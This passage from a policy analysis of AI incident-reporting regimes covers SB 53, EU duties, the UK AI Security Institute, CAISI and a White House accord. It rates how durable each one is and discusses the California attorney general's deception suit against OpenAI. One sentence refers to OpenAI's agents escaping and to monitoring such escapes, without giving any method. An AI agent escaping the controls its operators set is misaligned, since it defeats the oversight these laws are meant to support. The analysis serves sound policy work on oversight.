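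Lawsuits are also a poor way to collect technical information. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Whoever is right, a company facing penalties has good reason to let its lawyers decide what its engineers may say. It is likely to be more candid in a confidential report filed in the first days after an incident.

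A judge cannot easily write safety rules for the industry either. A judgment or settlement could require OpenAI to monitor its agents and report their escapes, but it would bind only OpenAI. Other companies would have to guess how much of it applied to them.

Deception law works better in combination with SB 53, and SB 53 with it. Deception law alone does little about companies that make no promises, and a cautious lawyer might respond to this suit by deleting safety claims from the company's website. SB 53 partly prevents that by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which gives the attorney general statements to compare with what the company did.

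### Devices that help a measure last, and what they cost

The most basic way to keep the arrangements in force is to impose duties that apply in ordinary times, without an emergency declaration. SB 53's and the EU's duties already work this way. The drawback is that companies and officials must keep people ready through quiet years, which somebody will eventually call wasteful.

A statute can make an incident office harder to cut by requiring a director, a minimum number of technical employees and a separate, protected budget line. Anyone who checks can then see whether the office is empty. But Congress would have to commit money before it knows how many reports will arrive. An office with guaranteed funding may also look for work to justify itself, for example by asking companies for information it never reads.

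Scheduled reviews keep definitions up to date, provided somebody has the power to act on the results. California's yearly review can only recommend changes, and it does not cover the definition of an incident. Every review also reopens the debate, and the affected companies can afford to lobby each time. The old definition should stay in force until a new one replaces it, so that a deadlock doesn't end the duties that depend on it.

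Similar laws in several places protect against failure in any one of them. If California repealed SB 53, a company operating in New York would still have to report incidents there. But a state that copies a law also copies its mistakes, as New York and Illinois did when they used California's definition. States would learn more if they shared a reporting form and deadline but tried different lists of reportable events.

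Published yearly figures show whether people use a law. Cal OES must produce such a report each year from January 2027. Officials could add the number of incident reports reviewed, the median time from incident to report, and the number of reports that led to any action. People may treat a high incident count as proof of a bad company when it may only show that the company looked harder. Bonta's statement about the suit called the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI had supplied that number, and other companies will have noticed how he used it. If officials want honest counts, they should publish totals for the whole industry and keep voluntary near-miss reports out of penalty cases.

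A duty to report incidents is hardest to abolish once companies have built it into their routine, with trained staff, software that flags possible incidents and someone on call to file reports. OpenAI took a step towards such a routine on 16 September with a framework for disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. OpenAI can withdraw its own framework at any time, whereas a legal duty would give it a reason to keep the trained staff. Once reporting is routine, however, employees may fill in the form without thinking about the incident, and established companies may defend a clumsy rule because it burdens newcomers more.

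All these devices can also make a bad rule harder to change. SB 53's list of incidents would be even harder to correct if it had protected funding, identical laws in ten states and a compliance team in every company. A sensible compromise is to make the duty to report and the office that receives reports hard to remove, but keep the list of incidents and the reporting form easy to change.

### Rating five arrangements

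The table applies the checklist drawn from COVID-19 to five current arrangements. It omits the question about limits because that question concerns emergency powers, and none of the five is an emergency power. The ratings are judgements as of early December 2026.

| | SB 53 | EU reporting duties | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | **Strong:** a standing duty in statute, though Congress could override it | **Strong:** a standing duty in every member state | **Weak:** ministers created it and could close it without a vote | **Weak:** the bill to put it in statute hasn't passed | **Weak:** voluntary, and no court can enforce it |
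| **Renewal** | **Strong:** no end date | **Mixed:** no end date, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules | **Mixed:** no end date, but it needs continued government funding | **Mixed:** Congress has renewed its budget but could stop | **Weak:** a company can leave, and a new president can ignore it |
| **Consequences** | **Mixed:** up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | **Strong:** fines of up to 3% of turnover for model providers | **Weak:** a company can refuse a test | **Weak:** a company can refuse a test | **Weak:** mainly embarrassment |
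| **Staff and money** | **Mixed:** Cal OES is permanent but has many other jobs | **Mixed:** the AI Office is working, but many countries were late to name a contact | **Strong:** far more staff and money than CAISI | **Weak:** a small budget and an acting head | **Weak:** relies on each company's own controls and auditor |
| **Everyday use** | **Mixed:** companies owe regular risk summaries, but few incidents qualify | **Mixed:** reporting on models has begun, but in practice not on high-risk systems | **Strong:** regular testing, with findings that companies cite | **Mixed:** many tests, but officials rarely publish or use the results | **Mixed:** audits could become routine, but it is too early to tell |
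| **Revision** | **Weak:** a new kind of incident needs a new law | **Mixed:** guidance can change without a new law, but it has been late | **Strong:** ministers can change its tasks quickly | **Strong:** the Commerce Department can change its tasks quickly | **Mixed:** easy to change, which includes weakening it |

Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because one serious weakness can outweigh several strengths. SB 53 has a firm legal basis, but officials may learn little from it until the legislature widens the law's definition. The British institute does useful work every week, but a single minister could end it. The EU's duties look the most likely to last, though the Omnibus showed that even they can be postponed for years.

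Quick revision counts in CAISI's favour, but the administration also used it to stop CAISI from publishing. The law should protect a technical institute's duty to publish and let its staff choose the tests.

The accord is the most fragile of the five, but a company that breaks it may still face legal consequences. If a company tells its customers that an outside auditor checks its models and then quietly dismisses the auditor, a state attorney general could bring the same kind of deception claim that OpenAI now faces.
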